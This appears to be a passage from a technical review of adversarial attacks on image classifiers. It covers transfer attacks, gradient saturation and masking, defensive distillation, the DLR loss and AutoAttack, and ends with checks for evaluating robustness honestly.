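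The score was accurate enough to design an attack with. Liu and colleagues chose all of S4ST's settings by maximising the score on 50 pictures, without testing any victim models, and the result was the attack that reached 83.0%. When they adjusted the method for face recognition, the score for resized copies had a correlation of 0.97 with actual transfer, compared with 0.78 for the score averaged over all twelve transformations.

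More varied views also helped when the strength of resizing stayed the same. S4ST's resizing alone reached 58.2%. Adding flips and colour changes raised this to 76.8%, resizing six blocks separately raised it to 74.3%, and doing both gave the full 83.0%. These runs used a saturation-resistant loss and normalised momentum, so gradient size can't easily account for the gains.

However, rewarding consistency between views does not guarantee transfer. Self-Universality, an earlier attack, lowers the loss on both the whole picture and a random crop, and rewards similar features in the two. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it fooled the surrogate every time, but its success rate on the other twelve networks and defences averaged only about 3%, compared with about 15% for ODI. The kind and range of views evidently matter too.

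The finished images also offer some support. In pictures that Liu and colleagues made with S4ST, existing details come to look like the target. For example, the background behind a flock of geese takes on the texture of a conch shell. They showed such images to four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and asked each model to choose one of six labels. On average, the models chose the target 58.2% of the time. One of them was also tested on the clean pictures and never chose the target. These models differ greatly from the surrogate, ResNet-50, in design and training, so the alterations must contain features of the target that are not specific to the surrogate.

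### What cropping during training contributes

Training on random crops may lead classifiers to rely on features that survive resizing. Liu and colleagues tested this with their three versions of ResNet-50. The standard version was trained on crops covering 8% to 100% of the picture's area. The second was trained on crops covering at least 41%, which halves the range of side lengths, and the third was trained without random crops.

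Surrogates trained with less cropping produced weaker attacks, although the gradient-size explanation suggests they should produce stronger ones. A network trained without enlarged crops should give the target a lower probability on a resized copy, which would make $1-p_t$, and therefore the gradient, larger. This argument about gradients is an inference, because the experiment compared only transfer.

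The three versions also differed in accuracy, classifying 76.1%, 75.2% and 69.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The surrogate without cropping may therefore have transferred poorly because its features were worse in general. The version with narrower crops is more informative, because it lost less than one point of accuracy and was still a weaker surrogate.

Of the three networks, those trained with less cropping were also harder to fool as victims. The attack does not use the victim to build adversarial images, so the surrogate's gradients cannot explain this difference. More likely, networks trained on crops share features that remain useful at many sizes, and attacks based on resizing manipulate those features.

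Cropping can't be the only source of such features. S4ST was still among the best attacks when the surrogate was trained without random crops or enlargement, and the victim trained without cropping was more vulnerable to resizing attacks than to other attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the photographs themselves, which show objects at many sizes.

### When resizing makes transfer worse

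Resizing can reduce an attack's success if the surrogate has undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures so that small alterations no longer change its answer. Jiang and Chen ran ten-step untargeted attacks on ImageNet from a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and averaged the success rates over four victims. Adding DI raised the average from 44.0% to 58.6% for the standard surrogate but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for the adversarially trained one. They call this the Scissors Effect because the two curves move apart as the attack uses DI more often.

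They also varied only the strength of the adversarial training, which is the largest change to a pixel value that the network learned to resist. They again used ResNet-50, with Swin-B as the victim.

| Strength of training (in levels out of 255) | Success without DI | Success with DI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
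| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Even very mild adversarial training reversed the effect of DI on this victim. On a second victim, ViT-B, DI made no clear difference at strengths of 0.5 and 1 and was harmful at 2 and above.

Saturation cannot explain why DI can make the attack worse, by up to 12.5 points. If DI worked only by keeping the gradient large, it would have no effect on a surrogate whose gradient was already large enough. The loss must come from the direction of the steps.

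Jiang and Chen suggest that DI averages out noise by combining gradients from many random copies of the picture, but that resizing also blurs the gradient and turns it away from its original direction. Noise here means the part of the gradient that changes with tiny changes to the picture. Standard networks have noisy gradients. When each pixel changed by at most one level, the cosine similarity between the old and new gradients was about 0.64 for the standard ResNet-50 and about 0.98 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network has little noise to remove, so DI mostly blurs and turns its gradient.

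Their measurements largely support this account. For the standard ResNet-50, averaging over 20 resized copies reduced the gradient's variance to about 6% of that of a single plain gradient. For the adversarially trained network, the variance rose to 138% of the plain gradient's, because resizing added randomness. The averaged gradient differed from the plain one by about the same relative amount in both networks. Using interpolation that blurs less roughly halved the harm.

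One network, the ResNet-50 trained at strength 8, does not fit the noise-reduction explanation. Its gradients were noisy, and averaging reduced their variance as much as in a standard network, yet DI still lowered its success rate by 6.6 points. Jiang and Chen therefore offer noise reduction only as a candidate explanation.

The effect was also several times smaller on the small images of CIFAR-10 and nearly absent on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Most of the evidence comes from untargeted attacks that stop after ten steps, long before a targeted attack would stall. In a small targeted test against Inception-v3, DI raised the standard surrogate's success rate from 0.6% to 1.2% and lowered the adversarially trained one's from 5.2% to 3.6%. These changes are in the same direction as in the untargeted attacks, but rates this low are weak evidence about a run of several hundred iterations.

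### How to separate size from direction

A controlled experiment would have to use the same surrogate weights, victim models, images and targets in every run. The loss, budget, step size, numerical precision, number of iterations and number of gradients per iteration would also have to stay fixed, as would, most importantly, the form of momentum.

The attack could then compute two gradients at every iteration, one on the plain image and one on a transformed copy, and take the length from one and the direction from the other. With raw momentum, this gives four attacks:

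| Direction | Length | What the attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain image | Plain image | The attack without a transformation |
| Plain image | Transformed copy | Whether larger gradients help by themselves |
| Transformed copy | Plain image | Whether a better direction helps by itself |
| Transformed copy | Transformed copy | The ordinary attack with a transformation |

If transformations help by keeping gradients large, the second attack should transfer much better than the first. If the gradients' direction matters instead, the third should keep most of the fourth's advantage, at least until its gradients become too small to affect the running sum. Repeating all four attacks with normalised momentum would check this, because exchanging the gradients' lengths should then make no difference.

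Separating the remaining explanations would take further comparisons. Comparing a random range of sizes with a single fixed enlargement that lowers the target's probability by the same amount would show whether variety helps beyond making the copies harder. Comparing surrogates with equal accuracy but different cropping during training could show how much depends on features the networks share.

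## How can a stalled attack make a model look more robust than it is?

Someone who tests a defence usually attacks the defended network directly, so the surrogate and the victim are the same model. The attack is usually untargeted, and the score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly afterwards. A failed attack raises this score even if it failed only because it had no gradient to follow, so robust accuracy is only an upper limit on how robust the network is.

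When the network classifies an image correctly and confidently, the factor $1-p_y$ is close to zero from the first step, so rounding can stall the attack before it makes any progress. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are of no use to an attacker, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trace the term to a 2017 study by Papernot and colleagues, in which adversarial images made using other networks broke a defence that had resisted direct attacks.

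### Defensive distillation

In that defence, defensive distillation, the designer first trains a network with a softmax temperature $T$ well above 1. The designer then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first network's softened probabilities on the training pictures. Before using the second network, the designer sets the temperature back to 1 to make its predictions more confident, according to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016).

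During training, the logits are divided by $T$ before the softmax, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger than usual to fit its labels. Suppose $T$ is 100 and the correct class leads one other class by 5 after the division, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. When the temperature is lowered to 1, the lead becomes 500, and $1-p_y$ is so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

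In the original study of the defence, attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, succeeded 91% of the time at $T=1$, 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, then shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

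Their fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016; conference version 2017), introduced the Carlini-Wagner loss. They measured how much distillation inflated the logits by summing the absolute values of each image's logits. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T=100$. Attacks on the logits succeeded on every image in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation forced the attacker to make larger changes, raising their average length from 0.33 to 0.60 for a typical target on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner judged the benefit marginal.

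They also found that saturation only partly explained why older attacks had failed. One attack used L-BFGS, a general optimisation routine, and stopped because its gradient was almost always zero. Dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax fixed this problem. Another attack, JSMA, selects a few pixels to change. One version of it already used the logits, so it had no vanishing gradient, but it weighted changes in all logits equally. It would not alter a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same change raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class would still have practically no probability. Distillation made such irrelevant differences larger.

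FGSM, the single-step attack, failed at first because the gradients were zero, but it still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why. One possible factor is that a single step is a poor way to reach a chosen class on any network. In their tests on undistilled MNIST networks, FGSM reached a typical target on only 42% of the images, even with no limit on the size of the change.

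*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) goes further and argues that defensive distillation cannot stop any targeted attacks, even simpler ones that predate Carlini and Wagner's. The gradient formula supports this, because a targeted attack starts with a derivative of about $-1$ for the target's logit.

This seems to conflict with the failure of L-BFGS, which also aimed at a target. The difference may come from how the software computes the loss. If it computes the softmax first, the target's probability rounds to zero, and so does its derivative. If it computes the loss directly from the logits, as $-z_t + \log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$, the derivative with respect to $z_t$ stays at $-1$.

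According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), a revised version of the defence changed the distilled network's loss and kept the temperature at 1 throughout. This removes the mismatch that inflated the logits.

### One network at several logit scales

A network's logits can be large without distillation. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 defence paper by Atzmon and colleagues and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing the logits does not change any predicted label, so all four versions are equally robust. They attacked each version on 1,000 test images, using cross-entropy loss and a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 levels. The attack was 100 iterations of projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM, often started from a random point within the budget.

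At the logits' original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The measured robust accuracy therefore depended on the scale of the logits, which does not affect the network's decisions.

Croce and Hein's larger comparison shows how far off the first estimate was. They attacked the same network on the whole test set with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. The network classified 81.30% of the unaltered images correctly.

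| Loss | Lowest robust accuracy | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.94% | 78.94% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 40.21% | 42.30% |
| DLR | 44.45% | 57.45% |

Cross-entropy overstated the network's robustness by almost 39 percentage points. The results were identical across step sizes, even though the largest step was twenty times the smallest. This suggests that the attack was not following a gradient, because such a large change in step size should then have made at least a slight difference.

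### A loss that ignores the scale

The third loss in the table is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to be independent of the scale of the logits. Let $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ be the logits in descending order. The untargeted attack raises

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin from the Carlini-Wagner loss. Multiplying all logits by a constant scales the numerator and the denominator equally, and adding a constant to all logits changes neither. The next table shows the effect on the picture with logits of 8 for dog, 5 for cat and 4 for wolf, where dog is now the correct class.

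| Logits | $1-p_y$ | Carlini-Wagner loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 4 | 0.064 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 80, 50, 40 | 0.00000000000009 | −30 | −0.75 |
| 800, 500, 400 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | −300 | −0.75 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss and its gradient both change with the scale of the logits. This is usually harmless, because the gradient does not shrink as the margin widens and the sign function removes any constant factor. But Croce and Hein are concerned that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient in principle. For example, a designer could divide the logits by a number so large that the pixel derivatives round to zero.

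Dividing by $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$ also changes the direction of the attack. In the example, the derivatives of the DLR loss with respect to the dog, cat and wolf logits are $-0.0625$, $0.25$ and $-0.1875$. The attack mainly raises the cat logit and lowers the wolf logit, and does little to lower the logit of the correct class, dog. If cat and wolf were tied, the derivative for dog would be zero. Croce and Hein intended this bias because it favours points where one wrong class overtakes the correct one, but it can be a disadvantage when several wrong classes have similar logits.

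The targeted version needs a different denominator. If the correct class ranks first and the target third, the numerator and denominator above would be equal, so the loss would be constant and have no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore replace $z_{(3)}$ with the average of the third and fourth logits.

Across 43 defended networks, the best single version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 50.47% with DLR. The choice of loss usually changes the result by a few points, but on a few networks the difference is tens of points. Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures are milder. On individual networks, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

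AutoAttack combines a cross-entropy attack, a targeted DLR attack, a third gradient-based attack, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of 49 networks, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Saturation was not the only cause of these gaps, because some defences make the gradient useless in other ways.

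In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) dispute the need to rescale. They compared seven ways of rescaling the logits in an attack on a CIFAR-10 network, and the plain margin $z_t - z_y$ worked best. Their attack targets the most likely wrong classes one after another. With 20 iterations per loss, attacking wrong classes separately succeeded on 51.36% of CIFAR-10 images, against 49.13% for the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.27% for cross-entropy. The small gap suggests that the network was not badly saturated, so these results give little evidence of how the plain margin would do on a network with extreme logits.

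### Masking in ordinary networks

Networks that weren't designed as defences can also mask their gradients. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. The direct attack reduced its accuracy to 14.04%. They then built adversarial images on a second network, which had the same design and starting weights but was trained separately with weight decay. Transferring these images to the first network reduced its accuracy further, to 13.22%.

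The direct attack did worse than the surrogate attack by less than one point. It should have done better, because an attacker with full access has more information than one who must rely on a surrogate. The images on which the direct attack failed had an average margin of 18.73, compared with 7.20 for those on which it succeeded, and their gradients were about 61 times smaller. A margin of 18.73 is large enough that 32-bit arithmetic removes the correct class's entry from the gradient.

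Two simple repairs worked far better than transfer. Dividing the logits by 10 reduced accuracy under FGSM to 3.51%. Lowering the cross-entropy for the second most likely class, instead of raising it for the correct class, reduced accuracy to 3.08%. This makes the attack targeted, and the targeted attack does not start out saturated. Iteration also helped, as ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 0.24%. On this network and budget, then, the masking mainly inflated the accuracy measured by the single-step test.

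Other comparisons by Lee and Chandrakasan show how masking can support a false conclusion. Under PGD with a limit on the alteration's total length, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.14 points more robust. After they corrected the attack for saturation and for abrupt switches inside the network, the difference was 0.41 points. In another test, removing small weights from a large network appeared to lower its robust accuracy by over 25 points, but under the corrected attack the drop was less than one point. The original network had appeared more robust because it was more saturated. By contrast, the correction lowered an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy under PGD by less than 1 point.

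Vanishing gradients are much more common on some datasets than on others. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues computed gradients on 10,000 unaltered test images in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), and counted a gradient as vanished if its L2 norm was below $10^{-8}$. They also attacked other networks of the same design with I-FGSM, limiting the length of the alteration. The table shows both results.

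| Surrogate | Vanished gradients | Success without momentum | Success with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.11% | 65.0% | 61.1% |
| PreResNet110 (CIFAR-10) | 59.15% | 43.2% | 72.3% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 90.60% | 17.2% | 80.7% |

Momentum helped greatly where many gradients had vanished but hurt slightly where almost none had. This is probably because it divides each gradient by its L1 norm, which scales up very small gradients, although momentum also changes the direction of the steps. The ImageNet figure confirms that untargeted transfer attacks on that dataset rarely start saturated. A method that improves transfer on CIFAR-10 or MNIST may therefore do so partly by fixing vanishing gradients, a problem that hardly exists on ImageNet.

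Gradients still vanished on 64% of the images when averaged across 15 separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. But when Gubri and colleagues trained networks of the same design with cSGLD, a method that adds noise and collects several sets of plausible weights, gradients vanished on only about 3% of the images. Saturation on clean images therefore depends largely on how the networks are trained.

### A defence built on saturation

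Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*, treat saturation as protection. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images for up to 30,000 epochs, far beyond the usual stopping point. It classified 88.97% of clean images correctly and still 83.72% after 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. They call this state super-fitting. To reach it sooner, they added a term to the training loss that rewards a wide margin between the correct class and the highest wrong one:

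$$J(x,y) + \big(\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y\big)$$

The new term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making the logits larger. The resulting network scored the same 89.05% accuracy on clean images, under FGSM, and under a 20-step iterative attack. A ResNet-18 scored 83.87% in all three tests. These identical scores suggest that the attacks were not moving the images in any useful direction.

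Yang and colleagues conclude that the method can resist any attack based on cross-entropy, including future ones. All their attacks used that loss, and they replaced the margin loss with it in one of the stronger attacks they borrowed. Their derivation assumes that the attack raises the loss for the correct class. An attack that instead lowers the cross-entropy for a wrong class would avoid the saturation, so it can get round the defence.

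A margin loss should defeat it as well. Let $M$ be the correct class's margin over its highest rival. For a small budget $\epsilon$, the best alteration lowers the margin by about $\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x M\rVert_1$, so the attack succeeds if

$$\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x M\rVert_1 > M$$

Multiplying all logits by 1,000 multiplies both the margin and its slope by 1,000, so the same perturbations still change the prediction. Real robustness requires a margin that is large relative to its slope. The training term rewards only a large margin and uses only clean images, so there is no reason to expect it to protect the model much. This is a prediction from the gradient, but defensive distillation also relied on inflated logits, and it failed against attacks on the logits.

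### Checks for an evaluator

The problem affected early defences and still occurs. In 2025, Mahmood and colleagues found gradients of exactly zero in their network for reading ballots. Six checks can reveal most cases. The first two show where an attack may have stalled, and the other four run further attacks. The evaluator should count a test image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

1. Log $1-p_y$ and the logit margin for every image, at the start and during the attack. It is safer to compute $1-p_y$ by adding up the other classes' probabilities, which avoids the rounding of $p_y$ to 1. If the surviving images have much wider margins than the others, saturation may have protected them. Genuine robustness can also produce wide margins, so this check only shows which images to attack again.

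2. Count the zero entries in the gradient before the sign function, on correctly classified images. Exact zeros matter more than small values, since a sign-based attack can still follow a tiny but accurate derivative. Repeating the count in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding caused the zeros.

3. Divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeat the attack. Any large drop in robust accuracy means that the first attack was faulty, because the network's decisions are the same. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence, as FGSM's continued failure on distilled networks shows.

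4. Change the loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss, DLR and a targeted attack on each of the likeliest wrong classes all avoid the factor $1-p_y$. They push the logits in different directions, so it is worth running more than one.

5. Run the attack until robust accuracy stops falling, with several step sizes and random starts. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, found that networks without adversarial training seemed to regain some robustness to five-step attacks late in training, but it fell to nearly 0% under longer attacks. A flat curve is not enough to show convergence, since an attack with a zero gradient is flat from the start. It is a warning if every step size gives the same result.

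6. Compare the direct attack with images transferred from a separately trained, undefended network. If the transferred images do better, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. If they do worse, this proves little, because they may simply have failed to transfer. A search without gradients is a useful second comparison. On one defence that Croce and Hein tested, their targeted DLR attack left a robust accuracy of 32.34% and Square Attack left 20.44%. A longer run of Square Attack on 500 images brought this down to 8.0%.
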